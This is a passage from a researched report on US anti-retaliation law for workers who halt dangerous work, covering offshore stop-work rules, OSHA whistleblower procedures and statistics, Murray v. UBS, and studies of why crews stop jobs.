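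The rule addresses retaliation in only four words, requiring that workers have their authority "without fear of reprisal". It doesn't define reprisal, forbid any particular punishment or specify where a punished worker can complain. BSEE can cite an operator whose program falls short, seek civil penalties or start proceedings to disqualify it from operating on the shelf. It could perhaps take these steps against an operator whose contractor fires someone for stopping work, because operators must check that contractors follow the program. But nothing in the rule would get the worker back pay or their job back. BSEE also runs a hotline that takes anonymous reports of hazards, but anonymity is of little help to someone who has just stopped a job in front of the crew.

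### What a punished worker can do

The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, the law under which BSEE issues its rules, has no clause against retaliation. It lets people sue over breaches of those rules, but a fired worker would have to persuade a court that this right covers losing a job, and that the operator broke the rules even if its manual contained the required wording.

Accounts differ on how little protection there is. Representative George Miller of California told the House that offshore workers "shockingly have zero whistleblower protections", according to the Congressional Record's *Offshore Oil and Gas Worker Whistleblower Protection Act of 2010* (2010). The Obama White House wrote more narrowly in its *Statement of Administration Policy* that no federal law was "adequately protecting" offshore workers who report safety hazards, and that protections for reporting environmental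 or pipeline violations were not uniform. Miller's claim also leaves out the National Labor Relations Act, which applies to offshore installations and gives some protection to a crew that stops work together over its own safety. A worker who stops a job alone may not have that protection.

It is unclear whether **Section 11(c)**, OSHA's general anti-retaliation clause, applies on the Outer Continental Shelf. Section 4(a) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act (reprinted by OMB.report) lists the shelf among the places where the Act applies, but Section 4(b)(1) excludes "working conditions" over which other federal agencies exercise their own safety authority. Nichols and Palmer (2015), in *Regulatory Perspectives*, call jurisdiction over offshore safety "far more complex" than it is on land.

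In *Chao v. Mallard Bay Drilling* (2002), the leading case on section 4(b)(1), the Supreme Court held that OSHA could cite the owner of a drilling barge in Louisiana after a fatal explosion, because the Coast Guard had the power to regulate the conditions at issue but hadn't used it. That reasoning gives OSHA less authority on the outer continental shelf. IRMI's *OSHA Takes a Dip in the Sea* points out that the Coast Guard and the Interior Department do regulate drilling vessels there, even though OSHA's own statute names the shelf.

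*Mallard Bay* was about safety standards, and it doesn't settle whether a worker can still bring a retaliation complaint where another agency sets those standards. An employer can argue that section 11(c) is part of the Act, and that none of the Act applies to conditions BSEE regulates. The worker can reply that BSEE regulates wells and equipment, and that being fired is not a condition it regulates. The words "without fear of reprisal" might even hurt the worker, because the employer could cite them to claim that BSEE has already dealt with retaliation.

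If section 11(c) does apply, so do the limits of OSHA's refusal rule. A derrickhand who stops the whole crew to prevent a spill would then probably have to rely on having complained about the danger at the same time.

**The Seaman's Protection Act** is the strongest federal protection for the workers it covers. Under the text in OSHA's *Seaman's Protection Act, 46 U.S.C. §2114 (SPA)*, nobody may punish a seaman for refusing duties out of a "reasonable apprehension or expectation" of serious injury to "the seaman, other seamen, or the public". The protection applies only if a reasonable person would also see a real danger and the seaman has asked the employer, without success, to correct the condition.

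The Seaman's Protection Act doesn't mention stop-work authority, and its conditions fit a sudden stop badly. BSEE's rule expects a worker to act immediately, but the Act protects a refusal only after the employer has had a chance to fix the problem. OSHA's rule imposes the same requirement only "where possible", but the Act has no such exception. Its refusal clause also covers only injury to people, so a worker who stopped a job purely because of a spill couldn't use it, though reporting a violation of maritime safety law to the Coast Guard would still be protected.

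OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Seaman's Protection Act (SPA) Whistleblower Protection Provision* interprets the Act broadly. For example, the statute doesn't expressly protect complaints to an employer, but OSHA treats a complaint to a captain or supervisor as protected. OSHA also considers someone protected if they ask for a dangerous condition to be fixed, even if they never refuse to work. Since *Loper Bright*, courts don't have to defer to these agency interpretations.

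OSHA counts anyone working "in any capacity" on board as a seaman, including cooks and independent contractors. The Act forbids retaliation by any "person," not just the employer, which might help a contractor's employee whom the operator orders off the rig. A worker has 180 days to complain and need only show that the protected act was a contributing factor in the punishment.

The main limit on this protection is the kind of vessel it covers. The vessel must float and be able to carry people or things over water, which excludes platforms fixed to the seabed. It must also fly the US flag or belong to a US citizen, a term that includes companies incorporated in the United States or with their principal place of business or base of operations there. The Deepwater Horizon flew the Marshall Islands flag and belonged to a Swiss subsidiary of Transocean. To be covered under today's definition,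 a crew member would have had to show that the subsidiary was run from the United States.

**State law.** On fixed platforms, the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act applies the law of the neighboring state, but only on questions that federal law leaves open, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Parker Drilling v. Newton* (2019). In the Gulf, that state is usually Texas or Louisiana. In *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), the Texas Supreme Court let employees sue if they were fired solely because they refused to commit a crime. Louisiana has a statute against reprisals, but courts have generally required the worker to prove an actual violation of state law. Many dangerous drilling decisions are neither crimes nor violations of Louisiana law. On floating rigs, maritime law usually applies instead of state law.

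A contractor's employee has an even weaker argument than most workers that a stop-work policy is a binding promise, because the federal rule requires that promise from the operator, not from the worker's employer.

### Who falls into the gap

Every worker in this table has stop-work authority under BSEE's rule.

| Worker | Does BSEE's rule bind the worker's own employer? | Does the Seaman's Protection Act apply? | Does section 11(c) apply? |
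| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator's employee on a fixed platform | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Contractor's employee on a fixed platform | Not directly | No | Disputed |
| Contractor's employee on a floating rig with a US flag or owner | Not directly | Yes, for refusing and reporting; it doesn't mention stop-work orders | Disputed |
| Contractor's employee on a floating rig with a foreign flag and owner | Not directly | No | Disputed |

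Contractors' employees on fixed platforms and foreign rigs have the least protection. They have no clear federal protection for either kind of halting, and BSEE's rule puts its duties on a company that doesn't employ them. An operator's employee on a fixed platform has no better claim in court, but does work for the company that BSEE can penalize.

An operator can also get rid of a contractor's worker without firing anyone, by asking the contractor to send someone else next time. The contractor wants the next job, so it has good reason to agree. The worker then has to work out which company made the decision before complaining about it. The operator may do this without bad faith, simply because it finds the person difficult.

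### Fear of reprisal on the Deepwater Horizon

Deepwater Horizon workers already had the right, on paper, to call a "timeout for safety". Miller told the House that, according to Daniel Barron, who had worked on the rig, there was a lot of rhetoric about this right but anyone who used it would get fired. Another worker, Jason Anderson, who died in the explosion, had talked to his wife about his will and told her that conditions were unsafe, but he wouldn't discuss them from the rig because "the walls are too thin".

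A survey done before the explosion is better evidence than those accounts, which came out after the disaster and which Miller was using to argue for a bill. Transocean commissioned the survey from Lloyd's Register, a safety consultancy. The surveyors questioned hundreds of employees onshore and on four rigs, and were on the Deepwater Horizon from March 12 to 16, 2010. According to *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential commission on the spill, 46% of the crew members surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. About 15% felt that there weren't always enough people to do the work safely.

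The 46% figure is the share of workers who thought their colleagues were afraid to report, so it doesn't mean that 46% were themselves afraid. The surveyors also judged the Deepwater Horizon fairly strong on many core aspects of safety management. But reporting costs an employer much less than a halted job, so workers who thought people were afraid to report are unlikely to have felt safer about stopping work.

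The official investigations of April 20 emphasized mistakes more than fear. That evening the crew ran a pressure test to check whether the cement at the bottom of the well had sealed it. Pressure built up in the drill pipe, which they should have recognized as a sign that it hadn't. After some discussion, the crew and BP's supervisors on the rig accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. The commission found that neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for running or interpreting the test. The Interior Department's part of the joint investigation with the Coast Guard concluded in 2011 that the crew's failure to stop work after several hazards and warnings was a contributing cause of the blowout.

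The investigators mostly describe people who misread the danger, not people who recognized it and kept quiet to save their jobs. A stronger law against retaliation would not have helped anyone interpret the test correctly, but it might have made a small difference, because people with a half-formed doubt are more likely to raise it, or to insist on a pause, if they won't be punished for being wrong. Neither investigation can show how many such doubts there were.

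### Attempts to close the gap

Miller's bill, H.R. 5851, would have given offshore workers their own federal anti-retaliation statute. It covered anyone performing services for an employer, including a contractor or subcontractor, engaged in oil and gas work on the shelf. Coverage did not depend on a vessel's flag or owner, so the bill would have covered the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

The bill protected reporting, refusing to take part in violations, and refusing dangerous work. It also protected a worker who "exercised top work authority", an obvious misprint for "stop". The worker had to believe in good faith that the work could injure them or other employees, or cause an oil spill. Workers would have complained to the Labor Department, and could have sued if it took more than 300 days to decide.

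The text printed at the start of the debate also contained a more serious error. Paragraph (G) covered refusals and stop-work authority, but the section on proof required the Labor Department to dismiss any complaint that didn't rest on paragraphs (A) to (F). Read literally, the bill would have given workers a right to stop work but required the department to dismiss complaints based only on that right. The House amended the bill before the vote, so the version it passed may have been worded differently.

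The House approved the bill by 315 votes to 93 on July 30, 2010, three months after the explosion, according to a congressional summary titled *The Offshore Oil and Gas Worker Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill failed to progress in the Senate, according to Mondaq's *Whistleblower Bill for Offshore Oil and Gas Workers Reintroduced*, so the law stayed as it was.

BSEE took up stop-work authority next, and fear of reprisal came up again in the comments on its proposed rule. Commenters who wanted stop-work programs to stay voluntary argued that the programs had not worked as designed in past offshore accidents "because personnel hesitated to implement this provision due to fear of reprisal". BSEE replied that a mandatory program was necessary to promote safety and to make sure all personnel knew their responsibility. This explains why BSEE wanted the programs to be mandatory, but it doesn't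 address the fear of reprisal, because workers who expect to lose their jobs for stopping work would have the same reason to hesitate under a mandatory program.

An agency can't create a right to sue that Congress hasn't provided, so BSEE could not have copied the House bill. It could probably have required operators to ban retaliation in their contracts, or listed reprisal as a separate violation. Another commenter proposed an independent, anonymous survey of each operator's safety culture at least every three years, which is roughly what Transocean had bought from Lloyd's Register. BSEE saw value in the idea but left it for possible future guidance or rulemaking.

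Members of Congress have kept reintroducing the bill. The 2011 version died in a subcommittee, according to LegiScan's *Offshore Oil and Gas Worker Whistleblower Protection Act of 2011* (2011), and another followed in the 2017–2018 Congress. The most developed text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Offshore Oil and Gas Worker Whistleblower Protection Act* (2023), which Representative Mark DeSaulnier of California introduced. It corrects the misprint so that the text reads "exercised stop work authority", and it includes stop-work claims in the section on proof. It doubles back pay, requires employers to erase reprimands from their records, and bars them from using arbitration agreements to take the rights away. The bill went to committee and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

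### The position in 2025 and 2026

The stop-work rule has not changed since 2013. In June 2026, BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) updated the industry standards that the agency's regulations rely on. It changed several sections of the safety-management rules but not 250.1930 or 250.1931.

A larger revision may be coming. BSEE's July *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) lists a planned proposal known as SEMS III. It would move operators from the third edition of the American Petroleum Institute's safety-management standard to the fourth, published in 2019, and would add cybersecurity and new auditing requirements. The agenda's description doesn't mention stop-work authority or reprisal.

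The same agenda includes a plan to put expiry dates on some offshore regulations. The plan doesn't list part 250, which contains the stop-work rule, but the Interior Department also wants every future regulation under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act to expire after five years unless the department extends it. If SEMS III reissued the stop-work provisions, they could become subject to that limit, including their four words about reprisal.

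## What happens to a retaliation complaint

Workers who lose their jobs for halting or reporting dangerous work usually can't go straight to court and must complain to OSHA first. The statute they complain under determines how long they have to file, what they must prove and whether they can ever sue on their own. About 70% of the complaints OSHA receives fall under section 11(c), according to *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, a guide for employers by the law firm Conn Maciel Carey. Section 11(c) is the oldest of the 25 statutes OSHA enforces, and it gives the worker very little control over the case.

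### A section 11(c) complaint from filing to outcome

1. Filing: the worker has 30 calendar days from the punishment to complain, according to OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health*.
2. Intake: an investigator checks that the Act covers the worker and the employer, that the complaint is on time, and that the worker's account would amount to retaliation if it were true. OSHA closes complaints that fail these checks.
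3. Investigation: OSHA dockets the complaint, which means that it formally opens a case and notifies both sides. The employer sends a written account of its reasons and the worker can rebut it. The investigator may then interview witnesses, collect documents and offer mediation. The time limit for all this is 90 days.
4. Decision: if OSHA dismisses the case, the worker can ask its national office for a review. If OSHA finds that the employer retaliated, the employer can settle. Otherwise the Labor Department "would have to file a complaint in district court", according to OSHA's *What to Expect During a Whistleblower Investigation*.

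The 30-day limit is hard on someone who has just lost a job and may spend the first weeks trying to get the decision reversed inside the company. OSHA can excuse a late complaint, but it sometimes misjudges whether one is late. *OSHA Needs to Continue to Strengthen Its Whistleblower Protection Programs* (2015), an audit of 132 closed complaints by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, describes one that OSHA treated as late although the worker had filed it on time with another department.

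Between February and May 2020, OSHA received 4,101 complaints and closed more than half of them (2,220) at intake, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Improve Its Handling of Whistleblower Complaints During the Pandemic* (2020). It docketed 1,133 and referred 568 to state agencies, and 180 were still waiting at the end of May. The referrals went to states that run their own OSHA-approved safety programs. California runs one, so a section 11(c) complaint from an employee of a San Francisco AI company might well be referred to the state.

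At the time of the 2015 audit, a worker could reject the investigator's advice to drop a complaint and insist on a full investigation, but OSHA often opened and dismissed such cases in a single step. This may have changed, because OSHA's *Policy Documents* lists new procedures, dated March 2026, for closing complaints at intake.

For a worker with a good case, the most important step is the last one, when the Labor Department decides whether to sue. A federal appeals court held in *Taylor v. Brighton* (1980) that Section 11(c) gives workers no private right of action, meaning they cannot sue under it themselves. Only the Labor Department can, and its lawyers can decline even when the investigator has found retaliation. An employer who expects them to decline has little reason to offer a good settlement.

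Under the regulation reprinted by OMB.report, withdrawing a complaint doesn't automatically end the investigation, because the public also has an interest in enforcement, but OSHA gives "substantial weight" to a worker's voluntary request to withdraw.

Section 11(c) also makes retaliation hard to prove. It forbids punishing a worker "because" of protected activity, which OSHA reads to mean that the employer would not have punished the worker without that activity. For example, a worker who refuses a dangerous task and misses two shifts in the same month will lose if the employer would have fired them for the missed shifts anyway, even if the manager also considered the refusal.

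### The aviation procedure

In 2000, Congress passed a statute, 49 U.S.C. 42121, that protects airline workers who report safety violations and has a much stronger procedure than section 11(c). It protects only giving information and taking part in proceedings, so a pilot or mechanic who halts work would also need to have reported the problem. But Congress has since reused the procedure in other laws, including the rail statute, which does protect some refusals to work.

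An aviation worker has 90 days to complain. To get an investigation, the worker must make an initial showing that the protected activity was a "contributing factor" in the punishment, meaning it played some part. OSHA (2015) explained in its rules for rail and transit cases that a worker can do this through the complaint itself, supplemented by an interview. The employer can then block the investigation only with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway, which is a much higher standard than "more likely than not". The same two-part test applies when the Labor Department decides the case.

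OSHA has 60 days to investigate. If it finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, it must issue a preliminary order to reinstate the worker with back pay and compensatory damages. Either side has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing, and if neither does, the order becomes final. After a hearing, the Department of Labor has 120 days to issue its final order, which either side can challenge in a federal appeals court. If the employer ignores a final order, the Department or the worker can ask a federal district court to enforce it. Since 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration has also been able to fine the employer.

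The aviation procedure doesn't let a worker start a new lawsuit, but several statutes that borrowed it added that right. A rail worker has 180 days to complain, and can sue in district court if the Department hasn't issued a final decision within 210 days, a right lawyers call the "kick-out". Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees who report fraud at public companies, the wait before suing is 180 days. A slow investigation therefore lets these workers go to court, whereas workers covered by section 11(c) can only keep waiting.

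### Getting the job back before the case ends

Under the aviation statute, an employer's objection does not suspend OSHA's preliminary order to reinstate a worker, so in principle the worker can return months before the hearing. But the statute's enforcement clauses mention only final orders. In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006), a case under Sarbanes-Oxley, a divided federal appeals court overturned a ruling that had enforced a preliminary order. An employer willing to fight the order in court may therefore be able to keep the worker out.

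Under the Mine Act, workers can get their jobs back sooner. A miner has 60 days to complain to the Labor Department, which must start investigating within 15 days. If the Department finds that the complaint was "not frivolously brought", it applies to the commission that hears mine safety cases, which must order the miner's immediate reinstatement until the case ends. The Department doesn't first have to decide that the miner is probably right. Some mine operators agree to pay the miner's wages without bringing them back to work, which protects the miner's income but keeps someone with safety concerns out of the mine.

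Two federal appeals courts held in 2012 that temporary reinstatement ends if the Department concludes that the operator did not retaliate, even if the miner continues the case alone.

| | Section 11(c) | Aviation statute | Rail statute | Mine Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to complain | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | 60 days |
| What the worker must prove | The employer wouldn't have acted without the protected activity | The protected activity was a contributing factor | Same as aviation | The protected activity was part of the motive (one appeals court requires more) |
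| Job back before the case ends | No automatic right | Once OSHA finds reasonable cause | Same as aviation | Once the Department finds that the complaint isn't frivolous |
| Who can bring the case before a judge | Only the Labor Department | Either side | Either side; the worker can also sue after 210 days | The Department, or the miner if it declines |

### Murray v. UBS and the employer's motive

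In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), a Sarbanes-Oxley case about reporting, the Supreme Court decided whether the contributing-factor test requires the employer to have meant the worker harm.

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for customers of the bank UBS, and securities rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant the reports in their favor. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong performance review, told him to write what the business wanted and later recommended removing him. UBS fired him. A jury found for Murray, but the federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, threw out the verdict because the judge hadn't told jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent".

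The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It took "retaliatory intent" to mean something like hostility, and found nothing in the statute that requires it. Proof of hostility is one way to show that reporting contributed to the firing, but a worker can also win without it. UBS argued that this would make innocent employers liable for ordinary personnel decisions. The Court replied that such employers can defend themselves by showing that they would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who hadn't reported anything. It acknowledged that the test protects employers less than some alternatives, and wrote that this was "by design".

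Murray then lost again on different grounds. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), the Second Circuit agreed with UBS that this wording let jurors find against the company merely because whistleblowing generally tends to get people fired. A contributing factor "must actually cause or help cause the termination decision", Judge Michael Park wrote, as quoted by Claims Journal (2025). The court threw out a $903,300 verdict and a $1.77 million award for legal fees.

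Murray asked the Supreme Court to review his case again, arguing in his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) that eight other federal appeals courts use the definition the Second Circuit had rejected. The Court declined to hear the case on November 24, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). Murray had filed it in 2014.

The 2024 decision in *Murray* helps workers who halt jobs, at least under statutes that use this test. A supervisor who fires someone for idling a crew may be angry about the lost hours rather than hostile to safety complaints. The worker doesn't have to prove hostility, only that a protected act, such as reporting the hazard or refusing to continue, helped cause the firing.

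The employer can still argue that it would have fired the worker for the stop-work order alone, which most statutes don't expressly protect. In the North Little Rock lightning case, where a yardman called a halt for the whole yard, Union Pacific would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him for the stop alone. That evidence would be hard to produce because people rarely stop a job without saying why, so the railroad would have few comparable employees to point to. Under section 11(c), the worker would instead have to prove that the stop alone would not have led to the firing.

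### What OSHA's figures show

In the fiscal year ending September 2025, OSHA received 14,125 retaliation complaints under all the statutes it enforces. It docketed 3,352 as cases, fewer than one in four, and completed 3,245 investigations. Many of the other complaints were outside OSHA's jurisdiction, and the agency has since changed its online form to direct people with such complaints elsewhere.

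In fiscal 2023, the latest year for which OSHA has published detailed outcomes, it made 2,688 determinations on section 11(c) complaints. It dismissed 1,550 complaints (58%) and found merit in 12 (0.4%), while workers withdrew 451 (17%). The remaining 675 (25%) settled. OSHA records 263 of those as "settled other", which Safety News Alert describes as settlements reached after OSHA referred the case to another authority.

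One year's figures are small for most statutes, so this table adds up six years, from fiscal 2018 to 2023.

| Statute | Determinations | Merit | Settled (both kinds) | Dismissed | Withdrawn | Kick-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 11(c) | 12,957 | 0.8% | 26.6% | 53.8% | 18.9% | None |
| Trucking | 1,946 | 1.4% | 22.4% | 63.0% | 10.3% | 2.9% |
| Rail | 1,318 | 1.5% | 12.7% | 67.9% | 8.6% | 9.3% |
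| Sarbanes-Oxley | 803 | 1.1% | 19.4% | 58.0% | 10.3% | 11.1% |

OSHA records a merit finding only when the parties haven't already settled, and an employer facing a strong case has good reason to settle early, so the merit column doesn't show the share of workers who were right. Some employers also pay a small sum to end a weak case, and the tables don't show settlement amounts. Withdrawals are just as hard to interpret, because a worker may withdraw after getting the job back, finding a better one, or giving up.

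Even if OSHA got every dismissal right, the share of section 11(c) cases with merit could be anywhere from about 1% (if no settled or withdrawn case had merit) to 46% (if all of them did). OSHA probably also dismissed some cases that had merit, given its past trouble with its own refusal rule.

The table also doesn't show that the newer statutes work better for workers. Section 11(c) has the harder standard of proof, yet a larger share of its cases end in a settlement or merit finding than under the trucking, rail or Sarbanes-Oxley statutes, which all use the contributing-factor test. The easier test may attract weaker complaints, and some workers with strong cases may use the kick-out, so their wins don't appear here. The workers and employers also differ. The figures can't separate these effects, and they don't count employers who decided not to retaliate because the law was stricter.

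Merit findings have become rarer. OSHA found merit in 64 cases across all its statutes in 2014, according to Safety News Alert, and in 23 in fiscal 2023, though it made more determinations that year. The share of cases that settled rose only from about 23% to 24%, so settlements may explain only a little of the fall.

Applying the 2023 outcomes to the 2025 docketing rate suggests that about 6 in 100 complaints, including those OSHA never dockets, end at OSHA in a merit finding or a settlement. A worker deciding whether to halt a job would care about these overall odds, but the figure is rough. It leaves out people who win in court or before a state agency, and it counts many complaints that OSHA had no power to take up.

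### Audits, delays and staffing

Auditors have criticized how OSHA reaches these outcomes for well over a decade. In a 2010 audit, summarized in Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*, the inspector general found that about 80% of investigations under three statutes, including section 11(c), had skipped at least one essential step. The share had fallen to 18% of sampled reviews by the 2015 audit, but the omissions still included failing to contact witnesses the worker had named.

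Not every office improved. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020) examined OSHA's San Francisco region after a former investigator there alleged that it was failing complainants. In a sample of complaints from October 2010 to September 2018, 96% did not meet all the essential elements, and 88% of cases exceeded the legal time limits, by an average of 634 days. The auditors found no misconduct and attributed the problems partly to caseloads about twice the national average.

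Delay has been the most persistent criticism of the process. Depending on the statute, OSHA has 30, 60 or 90 days to investigate. The 2015 audit found that 72% of investigations took longer, and that the average was 238 days. By early 2020 the average was 279 days, and some workers told OSHA at a public meeting that their cases had taken two and a half years. In the lightning case, OSHA issued its order about two years after the firing.

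OSHA agreed with the recommendations in all three of these inspector general audits from 2015 and 2020, but disputed some of the 2015 findings. It thought the estimate of incomplete reviews was too high. Its officials also said that the time limits "are not legal requirements" and that courts had not penalized the agency for missing them. For fiscal 2016, OSHA set a goal of 360 days, four times the section 11(c) limit.

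The 2015 audit also found that OSHA was slow to tell other regulators about the dangers workers had reported. OSHA took 197 days on average to pass alleged violations to the Transportation Department, and about 960 days in one case. A retaliation complaint is therefore a poor way to get a hazard fixed.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2010 that OSHA's national office couldn't properly supervise the program because it lacked accurate data and access to case files. OSHA accepted two of GAO's five recommendations, said work was already under way on the other three, and objected to some of the findings. GAO has since marked its recommendation on mandatory training for investigators as implemented.

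OSHA's recent figures are better in one respect. It assembled two "Tiger Teams" to work through old cases, and the average age of its open investigations fell from 187 days in fiscal 2024 to 151 in 2025. This measures the age of unfinished cases rather than the time OSHA takes to decide, so it can't be compared directly with the 279 days of 2020. OSHA's targets for fiscal 2026 were less ambitious, with an average age of 260 days and 2,574 completed cases, about a fifth fewer than in 2025.

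Staffing in OSHA's whistleblower program has probably fallen. The agency's budget history shows 145 full-time positions in 2023 and 114 in 2025 and 2026, which would mean that docketed cases per employee rose from about 22 a year to 29. But another table in the same document puts actual staffing in 2025 at 141, which would mean caseloads hardly changed. Some of these employees are not investigators. In 2020 OSHA had filled 77 of its 84 investigator posts, and investigators reported having between 19 and 45 open cases each. They thought 20 was the most anyone could handle well.

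For fiscal 2027, OSHA proposed cutting the program to 76 positions and limiting it to section 11(c). A new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department would take over the other 24 statutes, along with 38 positions. OSHA argues that those statutes have slowed its section 11(c) work. Conn Maciel Carey notes that the Department had published no guidance on how the new office would operate or who would investigate a complaint under both section 11(c) and another law.

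OSHA's safety inspectors fell in number from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). These inspectors handle hazards rather than retaliation complaints. The decline could still affect workers who refuse dangerous work because, under the refusal rule, workers are expected to go to OSHA first when there is time.

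### What a worker can expect to lose by halting

A simple formula puts these pieces together from the worker's point of view:

**Expected loss = chance of retaliation × (loss − chance of winning × amount recovered)**

A hypothetical technician who earns $80,000 a year is thinking of stopping a dangerous job. All the numbers are invented for illustration. The technician thinks there is a 30% chance of being fired for it. Being fired would cost $100,000, with $80,000 lost in a year without pay and $20,000 lost from then having to take a worse job. A retaliation complaint would have a 25% chance of winning something, close to the share of docketed section 11(c) cases that end in a settlement or merit finding. The technician would recover $40,000 if it succeeded, slightly more than OSHA ordered Legacy to pay the Oklahoma pipeline inspector.

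The expected loss is 0.30 × ($100,000 − 0.25 × $40,000), or $27,000. Without legal protection it would be $30,000, so in this example the law reduces the expected loss from halting by only a tenth. If the chance of success were instead 6%, the figure for everyone who complains, the expected loss would be $29,280.

Each reform changes a different term:

| Reform | Term it changes | Illustrative change | Expected loss |
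| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | $27,000 |
| Longer time to complain | Chance of winning | 25% to 30% | $26,400 |
| Contributing-factor test | Chance of winning | 25% to 40% | $25,200 |
| Full back pay and damages | Amount recovered | $40,000 to $100,000 | $22,500 |
| Contributing-factor test with full back pay and damages | Both of these | 40% and $100,000 | $18,000 |
| Penalties large enough to deter employers | Chance of retaliation | 30% to 15% | $13,500 |
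| Temporary reinstatement | Loss, and the amount left to recover | $100,000 to $40,000, and $40,000 to $20,000 | $10,500 |

A private right of action, which lets workers sue on their own, could raise both their chance of winning and the amount they recover, because they would no longer depend on the Labor Department's lawyers and may have a stronger position in settlement talks. But suing costs money, which the formula leaves out.

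The table shows a limit on reforms that only make cases easier to win. If the technician were certain to win but still recovered only $40,000, the expected loss would be $18,000, because the award doesn't cover the damage. Making cases easier to win therefore helps much more when the awards are large. Stronger remedies may also make retaliation less likely, because employers expect to pay more, but the table doesn't include this effect. The size of each change in the table is a guess, so the table doesn't prove that temporary reinstatement is the best reform.

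Delay makes the worker's position worse than the formula suggests. A worker with no savings may accept a poor settlement because money that arrives two years late doesn't pay this month's rent. Temporary reinstatement deals with this problem directly, and the other reforms mostly don't. OSHA acknowledges in its budget request that a large backlog could deter workers from identifying hazards, because they fear their claims will take too long to investigate.

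Under the same weak law, reporting the danger anonymously might cut the technician's chance of retaliation to 5% and the expected loss to $4,500, but someone who stops a job can't do it anonymously. An AI engineer who would forfeit unvested stock could lose many times as much as the technician by being fired, and an award based on salary alone would cover little of that loss.

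## Whether legal protection leads workers to stop work

Workers may not calculate their expected loss before stopping a job, and the law may be a small part of what they consider. Researchers have asked crews what affects their decisions to stop work, and have watched them on the job. Some countries give workers stronger rights than US law does and count how often workers use them. Economists have compared injury rates under stronger and weaker protection.

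### What makes stopping easy or hard

Many employers give workers written authority to stop an unsafe task. In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (2018), Weber, MacGregor and colleagues held ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry to learn what helps or hinders people in using that authority. They concluded that stopping depends only partly on a worker's willingness, that procedures, equipment and the people nearby also matter, and that written authority does little unless the workplace supports it.

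Focus group participants said they feared how others would respond, disagreed with colleagues about whether a job was unsafe, and doubted that anyone would find them credible. Experience and job security mattered too. Support from managers and the team made stopping easier, as did a written policy that workers could cite as their reason. A policy therefore does some good even if no court would enforce it. Anti-retaliation law would address job security, but focus groups can't show how much job security matters compared with the other factors, or how often the participants had actually stopped a job.

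*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports on three months of fieldwork at a water utility. One of the researchers rode along with six repair crews, ten operators in all, and interviewed supervisors and safety advisers. The crews stopped work often, with at least one stopped job on more than half of the days observed. Operators who worked alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs to another crew. Nobody regarded stopping work as brave or even as a safety matter.

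The researchers' numbers include any job that a crew left, or considered leaving, for another time or another crew. Crews stopped because they had the wrong tools or too few people, because the shift was about to end, or because the repair would have cut off customers' water around dinner time. Only one of the reasons the researchers observed directly was plainly a safety rule. A job inside a rail corridor needed a rail observer, and nobody had arranged one. So the study doesn't show how often these crews would have stopped a dangerous job against a supervisor's wishes.

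The study is more informative about why stopping was easy. Dispatchers expected some jobs to come back, and crews didn't have to justify their decisions. Operators knew of colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue and had not been punished. The researchers' list of factors doesn't include the law, but the law could still have mattered. The researchers work in Australia, and if the utility is there too, its workers probably already had a statutory right to stop unsafe work. They may not have mentioned it because they had never needed it.

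Some of the pressure to carry on had nothing to do with punishment, so an anti-retaliation statute can't relieve it. Crews were reluctant to leave customers without water or to leave an open hole in a street. If a job was urgent and no other crew was free, they kept going. Crews at the most remote depot worried most about how a stop would hurt the organization, since they were more likely to hear what happened to the jobs they gave up.

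Formal instructions to stop didn't help much either. Crews had to complete checklists before hazardous jobs and were supposed to cancel a job if they couldn't meet a requirement. All but one of the crews said they couldn't comply with some item on that day's lists, and they went ahead anyway, reasoning that the next crew would face the same conditions. Production pressure also discouraged thorough vehicle checks. One operator said that doing them all properly could take a two-person crew two hours, and crews expected comments from supervisors if they spent that long. Havinga and colleagues suggest that employers would get more stops by giving crews another way to finish the job that they can arrange themselves than by issuing more policies or training people to be assertive. Airlines have included assertiveness training in their crew courses. Some of it made people more willing to challenge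 superiors in exercises, but the courses as a whole haven't led to measurable safety gains.

Workers also have to recognize the danger, which the crew of the Deepwater Horizon mostly failed to do. Safety+Health quotes a safety specialist who thinks that new recruits may feel too uncomfortable to speak up, while experienced workers may knowingly accept risks or fail to see them. At a workshop on offshore safety, recorded in the National Academies' *The Human Factors of Process Safety and Worker Empowerment* (2018), a speaker named Lacy said that the people best placed to prevent an accident might not act because they lack the skill, communicate badly, get overridden, or are afraid to speak. Of these problems, legal protection addresses only the fear, though it may also make it a little harder to override people.

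There is less evidence about contractors. They have little job security, which the gas workers in the focus groups named as a factor, but neither study compares how often contractors and direct employees stop work.

### Ontario: a right to refuse, with an inspector to settle it

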